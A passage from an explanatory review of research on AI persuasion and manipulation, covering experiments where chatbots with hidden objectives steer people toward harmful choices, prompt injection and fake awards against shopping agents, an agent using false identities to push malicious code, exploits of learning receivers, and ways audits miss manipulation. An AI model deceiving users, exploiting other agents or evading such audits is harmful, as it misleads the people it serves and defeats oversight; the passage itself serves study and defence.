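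The models and prompts that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the other experiment. Neither figure differs reliably from zero, but with so few data points the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

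One explanation is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. A sender that earns reward for actions may therefore learn to push people who already half agree to act, and a test that measures only beliefs would miss much of its influence. The vacuum-cleaner chatbot, for example, might earn more reward by hurrying a customer who already likes the machine than by convincing one who doesn't.

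### Hidden objectives and harmful choices

Unlike these experiments, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) put the AI's goal in conflict with the participant's interests. It used GPT-4o and 233 participants. Some participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each case described a person's needs and offered four options, one good and three harmful. The harmful purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low price but an expensive subscription.

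Participants rated the options, talked to the AI for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. A neutral agent had instructions to help. A manipulative agent had a secret scoring system in its prompt that gave it 100 points for steering the participant to one harmful option, 50 for either of the other two harmful options, and 0 for the good one. A second manipulative agent had the same scoring system and a list of psychological tactics.

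| Agent | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful way of coping | Switched to the best purchase | Switched to the best way of coping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden objective and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful purchases, 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the hidden objective. In both sets, the hidden objective raised harmful switches by more than 26 percentage points.

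The list of tactics had almost no further effect on choices, but it may have made the influence easier to notice. In comments on the purchases, 29% of participants whose agent had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose agent didn't. In the emotional cases, the figures were 10% and 8%. Most participants still called both manipulative agents helpful.

The size of these effects is uncertain because participants weren't spending their own money or dealing with their own problems. Someone choosing a fitness tracker for an imaginary person has little reason to resist bad advice. The products also had no brand names, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. The agents had each participant's scores from a personality questionnaire, which a real chatbot would have to infer from the conversation.

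### Does using more manipulative tactics work better?

Akbulut and colleagues examined this question in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, split an imaginary investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of promoting one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other half, they instructed it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation.

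Akbulut and colleagues counted participants who disagreed with the promoted side as *flipping* if they crossed the midpoint of the belief scale. Participants who were neutral or already agreed counted as *strengthening* their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Participants could then take a free action, such as signing a petition, and one that used some of their bonus. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts for all three countries combined.

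| Outcome | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated some of their bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance:** flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Invested some of their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health:** flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Spent some of their bonus on a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

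Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as *odds ratios*. With the AI that was told to manipulate, 327 participants flipped in the finance experiments and 175 didn't, which gives odds of 1.87. With the cards, the odds were 153 to 282, or 0.54. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.4. The ratios were 2.1 for policy and 1.4 for health.

The AI's weak results in health may be partly due to the cards. They were written as reviews by people who had tried the supplements, and they persuaded more participants than the cards in the other experiments did. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health. Without instructions to manipulate, it strengthened fewer people's beliefs about supplements than the cards did.

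In the policy experiments, another language model searched Gemini's replies for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the prompt called for manipulation and in 8.8% when it didn't. Yet participants flipped, signed and donated at almost the same rates with either prompt. This is the main evidence that how often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds.

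Results also varied by tactic. Beliefs changed less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in those where the model maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. No tactic was significantly associated with actions. But these are correlations, and the model may have used fear or guilt when a participant was already resisting.

Manipulation may still help in some cases. In health, the instruction to manipulate raised the share who flipped from 41% to 55%, and in finance it raised the share who strengthened their belief from 42% to 49%. Nobody counted the tactics in the health and finance conversations, so the comparison between propensity and efficacy comes from policy alone. Also, only one of the two prompts told the model not to deceive, so the prompts differed in more than tactics.

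Participants in India also differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they were more willing to take action, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. UK and US participants differed from each other in fewer than half of the comparisons. But these comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, so they don't show whether the AI's effect differed by country.

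### Telling manipulation from persuasion

A system may change people's opinions a lot because it offers more relevant facts, so a large change of opinion isn't evidence of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure *persuasive efficacy*. To identify manipulation, an experiment also has to show how the influence worked or whether it left people worse off.

One way to isolate the effect of manipulative tactics is to vary the tactics while keeping the goal the same, as Akbulut and colleagues did. Their comparison shows what the instruction to manipulate added, but not the effect of hiding the goal, because the model hid its goal in both cases. It would help to add a condition in which the model stated its goal and used only sound arguments.

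Sabour and colleagues instead decided in advance which option was best for the person described, so any switch away from it was a bad outcome. A change of opinion on facial recognition or farm subsidies is not necessarily bad. But their manipulative agents differed from the neutral one in both their objectives and what they concealed. Testing an agent that pursued the same harmful objective openly would show how much of the effect depended on concealment.

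Checking facts, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, detects false claims but not misleading omissions. The vacuum-cleaner chatbot would pass because everything it says about suction is true. A better test for omissions is to give people the missing facts after they have chosen and let them choose again. If a customer no longer wants the cleaner once she learns about the battery, her first choice depended on not knowing about it. The experiment would also need a group that got all the facts without talking to the chatbot, since the way the facts are presented could influence people.

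When the truth is known, researchers can also compare it with what people believe on average. The recruiter who knew the professor's policy would pass this test. If customers who talk to a chatbot are 80% confident that their batteries will last, but only half of the batteries do, the conversations have left them too confident. This test doesn't require a theory of which tactics count as manipulative, but it can't be used for political questions that have no correct answer.

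### Why effects may be smaller outside experiments

All these participants had agreed to take part in a study, and most were paid for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in both of their 2026 studies that such long conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a study. Suppose a campaign messages 100 people and two stay for a full conversation. If those two each move by 13 points and the others don't move, the average change among the 100 is only 0.26 points. Getting people to engage may therefore matter more than finding better arguments.

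People outside experiments can also check what they read. Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants from leaving the browser window because they might otherwise have discovered that the charities were invented. A real investor could look up the fund or ask a friend. In a security test that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in its *Incident Report*, an AI agent used false identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code. A human reviewer noticed the code and refused to approve it, according to Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026).

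Most of the effect on opinions also wears off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the people who had discussed policies with AI systems or human persuaders five to ten months earlier. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave. This fading offers little protection when people act soon after the conversation, as with a purchase or a vote the next day.

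Rival messages could reduce the effect further. Each participant heard from one persuader at a time, but voters hear from several parties and shoppers can compare products. The effect also depends on what the AI replaces. Judging by the experiments on opinions, a campaign would gain about 6 points per conversation if it replaced its canvassers with AI, and about 13 if it used AI to contact people who would otherwise have heard nothing. If both sides used AI, their effects on opinion might largely cancel out, though voters could still end up with more false beliefs.

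### Why repeated contact could make them larger

Most of these experiments measured the effect of one conversation, but many people talk to the same chatbot every week. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research the question of whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

The measured fading is compatible with very different effects from repeated conversations. If the effect shrank by the same fraction each month as it fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points over ten months, about 83% of it survived from one month to the next. Suppose someone talks to the AI about the same issue once a month. If each conversation only restores the original change, she never moves more than 13 points from her starting position. If each adds another 12.9 points to what remains, the total eventually exceeds 70 points. Such a large shift is hard to believe on a 100-point scale, and people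 who already agree have less room to move, but smaller gains could still build up.

Familiarity might also make a chatbot more persuasive. The persuaders in the experiments were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from people we know can be unusually effective. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation might earn similar trust. People placed extra trust in flattering models in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which is some evidence for this. Tailoring messages to the individual added little in the 2025 study of political persuasion, but that result may not apply to a long acquaintance, because knowing someone's age and politics is very different from knowing what she worries about.

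Average effects can also hide serious harm to a few people. Sabour and colleagues excluded volunteers with mental or physical health conditions to protect them, so their results leave out some of the people who might be easiest to manipulate. If a real chatbot targeted 2% of its users, as the one Williams and colleagues trained did in simulation, a 50-point change in that group's behaviour would shift the average across all users by only one point.

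## When can AI receivers be exploited by other AI systems?

If a customer sends an AI agent to choose a vacuum cleaner for her, the shop's chatbot has to persuade another AI system. How much the chatbot can gain depends on how the agent responds to its messages. In theory, a sender can gain only about as much from some receivers that learn from experience as it could from a perfect reasoner, but it can gain much more from others. Experiments with language-model agents have found cruder weaknesses, such as believing claims about made-up awards and accepting the first offer.

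### Receivers that learn from past results

The recruiter in the letter game knew the professor's policy, but a learning algorithm in her place would have only a record of what happened after earlier letters. In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Lin and Chen (2024) work out how much a sender can gain from such a receiver, which depends on which mistakes the algorithm avoids.

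*Regret* compares what the receiver earned with what it could have earned by always responding to each message in the same way, with the best response chosen in hindsight. *Swap regret* is a stricter measure, because the better response can also depend on what the receiver actually did. For example, it shows whether a recruiter should have hired the recommended students she turned down, even if she was right about the others. Write ω for the truth in a given round, *m* for the message, *a* for the receiver's action and *v* for its payoff. Regret is the largest value that

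Σ [*v*(ω, *d*(*m*)) − *v*(ω, *a*)]

can take for any replacement rule *d*, where the sum runs over all rounds. For swap regret, the rule *d*(*m*) becomes *d*(*m*, *a*). A *no-regret* learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the sender does. A *no-swap-regret* learner does the same for swap regret.

Lin and Chen compare the sender's payoff with the classic optimum, the best it can get in Bayesian persuasion, which is 2/3 per student in the letter game. They prove that a sender can get close to this optimum with any no-regret learner by sticking to one suitable policy. With a no-swap-regret learner, the sender can't do noticeably better than the optimum in the long run, even if it knows the learner's algorithm and keeps changing its policy.

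This limit can be proved by treating the message and the learner's action as one combined message. Low swap regret means the action is nearly the best response to the combined message, so the obedience constraint holds apart from a small error. The sender therefore earns at most slightly more than it could if the constraint held exactly.

A learner's remaining mistakes can make the sender more honest. If the recruiter's average regret is 0.01 per student, she may turn down some recommended students while losing little herself. By Lin and Chen's formula, the professor can then guarantee himself only about 0.51 per student. To do so, he has to recommend about 38% of the weak students instead of half, so that the recruiter would lose more by ignoring his letters.

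### Why a learner makes promises irrelevant

A receiver that learns from history only looks up what followed the same message in the past. It doesn't respond to the sender's promise, as the receiver does in Bayesian persuasion, or reason about the sender's motives, as in cheap talk. Lin and Chen therefore treat persuasion and cheap talk as the same problem for this kind of receiver.

This helps a professor who can't commit. He earned nothing from a recruiter who reasoned about his motives, but he could earn nearly 2/3 from a learner, who would rely on his record instead of a promise, by recommending slightly fewer than half of the weak students for long enough. The theory shows what a patient sender could achieve, but training may not find this strategy. The professors that Lin and colleagues trained only on their own reward did not find it.

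### How a changing code exploits a learner

However, the sender does not have to keep behaving as it has in the past. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) gives an example that can be applied to an agent guessing each day whether a price will rise or fall, when both are equally likely. The agent earns 1 if it guesses correctly, and the sender, who knows the answer, earns 1 if the agent is wrong. After each message, the agent guesses whichever outcome has followed that message more often in the past, and picks at random if they are tied.

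The sender can't average more than 1/2 against a receiver who knows its policy, because she could ignore the messages and still be right half the time. With the learner, it uses two messages, X and Y. It sends Y until the price is about to rise, and then sends X once. Next it sends Y until the price is about to fall, sends X once, and starts again. A possible run of eight days looks like this:

| Day | Price | Message | Earlier rises and falls after this message | Agent's guess | Sender's expected points |
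|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falls | Y | 0 and 0 | Random | ½ |
| 2 | Rises | X | 0 and 0 | Random | ½ |
| 3 | Rises | Y | 0 and 1 | Fall | 1 |
| 4 | Falls | X | 1 and 0 | Rise | 1 |
| 5 | Falls | Y | 1 and 1 | Random | ½ |
| 6 | Falls | Y | 1 and 2 | Fall | 0 |
| 7 | Rises | X | 1 and 1 | Random | ½ |
| 8 | Falls | X | 2 and 1 | Rise | 1 |

Rises and falls alternate after X. Before each rise the record is tied, so the agent guesses at random. Before each fall the record shows one extra rise, so the agent guesses wrongly. The sender therefore averages 3/4 on these days. On the days with Y, its average approaches 1/2 in the long run. Half of all days bring an X, so its overall average is

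½ × ¾ + ½ × ½ = 5/8

The agent averages 3/8, less than the 1/2 it would have earned by ignoring the messages and guessing "rise" every day. It therefore has high regret even by the ordinary measure.

Low ordinary regret isn't enough protection either. Lin and Chen's example can be read as an agent choosing whether to buy a share, bet against it or leave it alone. Buying earns 1 if the price rises and loses 1 if it falls. Betting against the share loses 1 if the price rises and earns a tiny amount if it falls. An adviser takes every share the agent leaves alone, gaining 2 if the price rises and losing 2 if it falls, and gets nothing otherwise. If the agent knew the adviser's policy and reasoned correctly, the adviser could earn at most 0.

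Suppose this goes on for 400 days, with equal numbers of rises and falls in each half. For the first 200 days, the adviser sends a 1 before every fall and a 2 before every rise. The agent learns the code and the adviser earns nothing. The adviser then swaps the two messages:

- The price now rises after a 1. The agent soon stops betting against the share, but its record still shows about 100 losses from buying after a 1. It leaves the share alone on nearly all of these 100 days, and the adviser earns 2 each time.
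- The price now falls after a 2. Buying after a 2 has about 100 gains on record, so the agent keeps buying, and losing, almost until the end.

The adviser earns about 200 points, or half a point per day. The agent earns about 0, and no fixed response to each message would have earned it noticeably more, so its ordinary regret is small. But its swap regret is about 100, because it would have earned about 100 points more by buying on the days when it left the share alone after a 1. Many standard learning algorithms, including multiplicative weights, respond to their accumulated record in this way.

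A no-swap-regret learner avoids this trap, but Lin and Chen's guarantee doesn't extend to receivers with private information, such as a shopping agent that knows its customer's budget. They cite work on auctions in which a sender exploits such receivers even though they have low swap regret. The learner also has to find out how its actions turned out, and a restaurant-booking agent may never hear whether the meal was good.

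### Language-model agents in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly by Microsoft researchers, in which language models act for both customers and businesses. The agents don't learn from one purchase to the next, so any weakness comes from the models themselves. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with their agents, receives offers and pays. Customers want particular Mexican dishes and amenities such as live music in one version, and building contractors in the other. An order has value to the customer only if it meets every requirement, and the agent is told to find the lowest price.

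In markets without deception, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when the search tool gave them the three best matches.

Bansal and colleagues then added manipulative text to some businesses' descriptions. It included invented awards, customer numbers and reviews, and warnings that rivals' food was contaminated. They also tried *prompt injection*, text written to look like an instruction to the model. One version told agents always to choose the restaurant, and a stronger one claimed there was an emergency and ordered them not to contact the restaurant's competitors.

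Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, though the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to exploit. Prompt injection often led them to make all their payments to the manipulative business. Fake awards and fake popularity also increased the two open models' payments to it.

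A business could gain an advantage by answering quickly, without making any false claim. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases. The lowest rate was for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted manipulative text, took the first offer every time in some conditions. The harm to a customer depends on the offers, because taking the first of several equally good ones loses nothing. But a business that knew about the habit could exploit it by sending a poor offer quickly, and a check for false statements would not detect this.

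Longer lists of search results also led to worse choices. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. A seller might therefore harm customers by flooding the results with poor matches. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

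### Agents that deliberate

An agent may also have to decide whether to believe someone who contradicts it. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* with multiple-choice questions on professional knowledge and on safety. After answering, a model received three messages that argued for a wrong answer if it had been right, or for the correct answer if it had been wrong. Each message asserted an answer, usually with an appeal to evidence, logic, experts, an authority or emotion, though one version only repeated the assertion.

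The table gives results for the knowledge questions, averaged over all seven kinds of message.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct after three misleading messages | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 27.3% | 51.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.1% | 12.4% | 71.3% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.4% | 1.3% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 24.2% | 6.4% | 73.3% | 88.0% |

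GPT-4o gave up about half of its correct answers. The paper's headline figure of 27.3% makes this loss look larger because GPT-4o knew only 55.9% of the answers to begin with. Llama accepted nearly everything, so its willingness to be corrected shows little judgement. It was only 2 percentage points more likely to accept a correction than a misleading claim, compared with 34 points for GPT-4o.

These messages imitate a user challenging the model, and a model may sensibly trust its own user more than a seller. But AI agents can also mislead each other when they work together. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had a large model, Llama-3.1-70B, discuss trivia questions with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B for up to four turns. Neither model had instructions to mislead the other. The weaker model often talked the stronger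 one out of a correct answer, and the pair's accuracy was 8.7 percentage points lower when the wrong model spoke first.

### How AI receivers differ from people

People vary in what they fall for, but copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others until they are fixed. In the letter game, sceptical recruiters protected credulous ones, but that protection would disappear if nearly all recruiters used the same credulous model to read letters. Using the same model also has an advantage, because a fix can reach every copy at once.

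A sender can also easily test an AI receiver many times. A restaurant could run its own copy of a popular shopping agent, try thousands of descriptions on it and publish the one that attracted the most orders. It couldn't do this with a human customer, who would notice the repetition and might leave.

Even a sender without its own copy of the receiver can learn a lot from the receiver's choices. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) proves that a sender can discover a receiver's prior belief by a form of binary search. In the letter game, suppose the professor doesn't know how common the recruiter thinks strong students are. If he recommends half of the weak students and she follows his letters, her prior must be at least 1/3. If she ignores them, it must be lower. He then adjusts the share to test the midpoint of the remaining range. Ten such tests narrow a range of 0.5 to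 about 0.0005, after which he can choose a policy that is only just worth following.

A receiver could try to mislead the sender by refusing good recommendations. Li and Lin's algorithm limits this by waiting before it uses each answer. If the receiver cares less about the future than the present, a long enough delay leaves it little to gain from refusing a recommendation that would benefit it now. Their theory also covers human receivers, but a deployed model's habits are easier to search for because they usually stay the same until its next update.

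When an agent is exploited, the person it buys for bears the loss, whether or not the law offers her a remedy. Someone who overpays for a vacuum cleaner herself may be more careful next time, but an agent will repeat the mistake unless somebody records the bad purchase and uses it to change the agent. The person may not know that there was a better offer.

### Training models to resist bad persuasion

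An agent that never changed its mind would be hard to manipulate but useless in many conversations, because it would reject true information about prices, products and its own errors. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore trained models to resist misleading arguments and accept good corrections.

They had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn, some resistant and some accepting. This produced a tree of alternative conversations. Each reply scored a point if it contained the correct answer, plus a point for every correct answer later in its branch. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of cases where the model should stand firm and where it should change its answer. For comparison, they trained other versions on only one kind of case.

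They tested whether the models adopted misinformation when another model argued for it, and whether they kept correct answers to trivia questions when a user replied, "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Training | Misinformation adopted | Accuracy before the challenge | Accuracy after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
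| Only to accept | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Only to resist | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

Training only to resist made the model least likely to accept misinformation, but its accuracy before anyone challenged it fell by 29 percentage points on average and varied widely between training runs. With balanced training, the model accepted slightly more misinformation but stayed accurate. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad arguments, balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%. A model that always gave in, or never did, would do at least as well as the starting figure. When both models in the trivia discussions had balanced training, it made little difference which one spoke first, and their average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.2%.

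Tan and colleagues also found that training on both kinds of persuasion worked better than training only for resistance or telling the model to be cautious. With this training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 76.5% of safety questions correctly after misleading messages, up from 4.2% before.

These results may not carry over well to dealings with a seller who has private information. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that their trained models switched to a new answer when they gave it a high probability and their original answer a low one. This works for trivia because the answer was often in the model's training data. It doesn't help an agent judge whether a particular vacuum cleaner runs for twenty-five minutes or two hours, since both are plausible and only the seller knows. The agent needs its own source of information to judge this, which also protected the receiver in the grid world.

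## How can manipulation be detected?

An investigator may know as little about a seller as the agent that bought from it. What she can establish depends on whether she can see the information the seller had, the buyers' results, the text of the conversations or the inner workings of the model.

### Comparing messages with what the sender knew

An investigator who can see both what the sender knew and what it sent can estimate its signalling policy directly, without guessing at its intentions. For the letter game, Lin and colleagues summarise the policy with an *honesty metric*:

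|φ(1 | strong) − φ(1 | weak)|

Here φ(1 | strong) and φ(1 | weak) are the chances that the professor sends a 1 for a strong student and for a weak one. The metric is 1 if the message always reveals whether the student is strong or weak, and 0 if it reveals nothing. The professor's best committed policy scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The metric ignores the sign of the difference, so the two opposite codes that Sreenivas and Larson's sender learned both score 0.55.

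Very different policies can have the same score. A professor who recommends half of the strong students and none of the weak ones also scores 0.5, but every student he recommends is strong, and the recruiter earns 1/6 per student from his recommendations instead of 0. An investigator should report the chance that a strong student is recommended and the chance that a weak one is, as well as the difference.

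### An audit of 900 letters

Suppose an auditor obtains 900 letters, together with the professor's private notes on each student:

| | Recommended | Not recommended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Weak | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Total | 600 | 300 | 900 |

This matches the professor's best committed policy, so the honesty metric is again 0.5.

The auditor may want to know how well these letters reveal the professor's policy, since another 600 weak students might have fared differently. Call the share of weak students he recommends the *misreporting rate*, *r*. If she checks *n* weak students, the 95% margin of error is roughly

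1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

This is largest when *r* is 1/2. To bring it down to 5 percentage points, she needs

*n* = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384

With all 600 weak students, the margin is 4 points. Only weak students count towards the 384, because letters about strong students can't show how often he oversells weak ones. If she draws letters at random, she needs about 576 to get 384 about weak students.

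The calculation assumes that the professor treats every recruiter alike, and an audit of this kind will typically miss a sender that treats some receivers differently. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained could single out 2% of its users. A random sample of 384 conversations would include about eight with those users, too few to estimate any rate among them to within 30 percentage points. An auditor would need about 19,200 conversations to find 384 with those users, and would also have to know which users to look for. Pooling letters from different periods causes a similar problem, because a professor who recommends no weak students in spring and all of them in autumn might also have an average misreporting rate of 50%.

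A typical false alarm comes from an honest mistake. If the professor sincerely overrated a student, an auditor who has no notes and judges the letters by how the students turned out will count that as misreporting.

### Counting silence as a message

An auditor who checked the vacuum-cleaner chatbot's statements against the product record would find no errors, because everything it says about suction is true. To detect selective statements, she also has to examine what the chatbot leaves out. She could record whether each conversation mentioned the battery, and compare how often it came up for cleaners with short and long battery lives.

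Even then, the honesty metric can mislead her. Suppose a chatbot always mentions the battery when it is good and never when it is poor. It gets a perfect score of 1, because a customer who knows this habit can tell from its silence that the battery is poor. Someone unaware of the habit learns nothing from the silence and may buy the wrong machine. The metric measures how much information the messages carry for someone who knows the chatbot's habits, so the auditor also has to find out what customers actually infer.

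A tester who can run a sales chatbot can change one entry in its product record, such as the battery life, and leave everything else the same. If the chatbot stops mentioning battery life when the battery gets worse, it is selecting facts by how good they make the product look. The test won't detect a chatbot that never mentions battery life, although its customers may still need to know about it.

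Counting omissions also creates false alarms, since a chatbot leaves out most of the product record for good reasons. The auditor has to decide which facts matter, ideally by testing whether knowing them changes what customers choose. If she doesn't think to check the battery, she will miss the problem.

### Comparing results with two baselines

If an investigator can see only how well the receivers did, she also needs to know how well they would have done with no message and with full disclosure of what the sender knew. In the letter game, the recruiter gets 0 without letters and 1/3 per student with honest ones.

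| What happens | Recruiter's payoff | Compared with no letters | Compared with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| He recommends half of the strong students and no weak ones | 1/6 | +1/6 | −1/6 |
| He recommends all the strong students and a quarter of the weak ones | 1/6 | +1/6 | −1/6 |
| He recommends all the strong students and half of the weak ones | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| He recommends everyone, and she believes every letter | −1/3 | −1/3 | −2/3 |

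Without the full-disclosure baseline, a professor who recommends a quarter of the weak students seems purely helpful, although his bias deprives the recruiter of half of what she could have gained. The grid-world sender rewarded only for diamonds would also seem helpful, because the receiver did better with it than alone. Without the no-message baseline, an investigator can't tell a sender that harms people from one that helps them less than it could. Every professor in the table leaves the recruiter worse off than full disclosure would, but only the last one leaves her worse off than if he had never written.

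The first two rows of the table show a limit of this method, because two different policies give the recruiter the same payoff. An honest professor who recognises only half of the strong students, and recommends just those, would also produce that payoff. An investigator who assumed that he knew everything about his students would wrongly suspect him of manipulation. The right baseline is full disclosure of what he knew, but the investigator can't tell from the results alone how much that was.

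Investigators also need to define full disclosure carefully when the receivers are people. In Guo and Spiess's housing data, the simulated reader made larger errors with all 43 features than with ten well-chosen ones. So they should measure what real customers do when given the full product record, not what a perfect reasoner would do with it.

Detection methods typically miss harm that averages hide or that nobody records. For example, a customer who keeps a disappointing vacuum cleaner because returning it is too much trouble looks the same as a satisfied customer in the sales data.

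### When records of past behaviour mislead

The most reliable way to get both baselines is an experiment that randomly assigns customers to the chatbot, no chatbot or the full product record. Often, though, an investigator has only a log of past conversations and purchases, and the customers who used the chatbot may differ from those who didn't.

In the following invented example, the chatbot makes every kind of customer more likely to return her purchase:

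| Customers | Returns without the chatbot | Returns with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Impulsive | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All | 25 of 100 (25%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

The chatbot appears to reduce returns in the combined figures. This is because most of its users are careful customers, who rarely return anything. Carefulness is a *confounder*, a cause of both chatbot use and low returns. The investigator could compare equally careful customers who did and didn't use the chatbot, but the log usually doesn't record who was careful.

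In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Sequential Persuasion Process with Unobserved Confounding*, Venkatesh, Bang and Malikopoulos (2025) study this problem for a sender that deals with the same receiver many times. *Off-policy evaluation* is estimating how well a new policy would perform from data collected under an old one. In their model, the receiver has a fixed trait that the sender can't see, such as her trust in the sender or her willingness to take risks, and this trait affects how she interprets messages. In their example, warehouse managers send delivery workers signals ranging from "extremely cautious" to "at ease". A risk-averse worker may take a cautious signal to mean a very busy day, while a risk-seeking one ignores it.

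Their solution uses *proxies*, which are recorded in the log and carry traces of the hidden trait. For example, a worker's earlier and current reactions both reflect her attitude to risk. Venkatesh and colleagues show that combining the two can cancel the hidden trait out of the calculation, leaving only quantities that the log contains. The calculation uses tables of probabilities, such as the probability of each current observation given each previous one. It works only if these tables can be inverted, which roughly means that the observations must carry enough information to tell the hidden states apart.

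That condition is demanding, and their own model seems to have trouble meeting it. The full state is everything the sender observes plus the receiver's belief and her trait, so there will normally be more possible states than observations, and a table that isn't square has no inverse. Venkatesh and colleagues offer a proof and the warehouse illustration but no numerical test. They also write for senders, who could use the method to compare persuasion strategies without running new experiments. An auditor with the sender's logs could in principle apply the same calculation to the receiver's rewards. But if the proxies are poor, she could blame a harmless chatbot for its customers' habits or, as in the table, clear a harmful one.

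### Searching the text for manipulative wording

Outsiders often have only the conversation to examine. They usually give a language model a list of tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, and have it mark the replies that use them. Akbulut and colleagues used this method to count manipulative tactics. To check the language model's judgments, they collected 5,401 labels from online workers on 499 replies, along with labels from experts and their own team. The model marked more tactics when a language model played the participant than in conversations with real people, so tests on simulated users may overstate how often a system manipulates real users.

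Text detectors can be much less reliable than this. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an attempt to label a chatbot's tactics as a conversation unfolded. As a trial, two researchers labelled 100 replies by hand. Their agreement was measured with *kappa*, which is 0 if two people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. They scored between 0.35 and 0.49. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, barely better than chance. The researchers gave up on the classifier and instead had the manipulative chatbot record its tactic before writing each reply. This worked in an experiment where they controlled the chatbot, but an outsider can't get the same record for a shop's chatbot.

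The weak agreement between the two researchers matters as much as the classifier's failure. If people who have studied the tactics often disagree about which replies contain them, developers have no firm standard for training or testing a detector.

Statements wrongly flagged as manipulative are typically true warnings. "The offer ends tonight" is false urgency only if the offer doesn't end tonight, and "this could damage your lungs" may be both an appeal to fear and good medical advice. Manipulation that goes undetected typically consists of true but selective statements, such as when a chatbot praises a vacuum cleaner's suction but leaves out its drawbacks.

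### Does manipulative wording predict changed beliefs?

A detector of manipulative tactics measures how often a model uses them (propensity), which didn't reliably predict how well they worked (efficacy) in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. *The Hidden Puppet Master* tests this connection more directly with the PUPPET benchmark, built from conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the US and the UK.

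Each participant picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. They then rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. After five to ten exchanges with the chatbot, they rated the statement again. The chatbot had six versions: two had a harmful hidden aim, two had a benign hidden aim, and two had no hidden aim. Only the four with a hidden aim were instructed to use manipulative tactics. Three of the six versions received the participant's personal profile.

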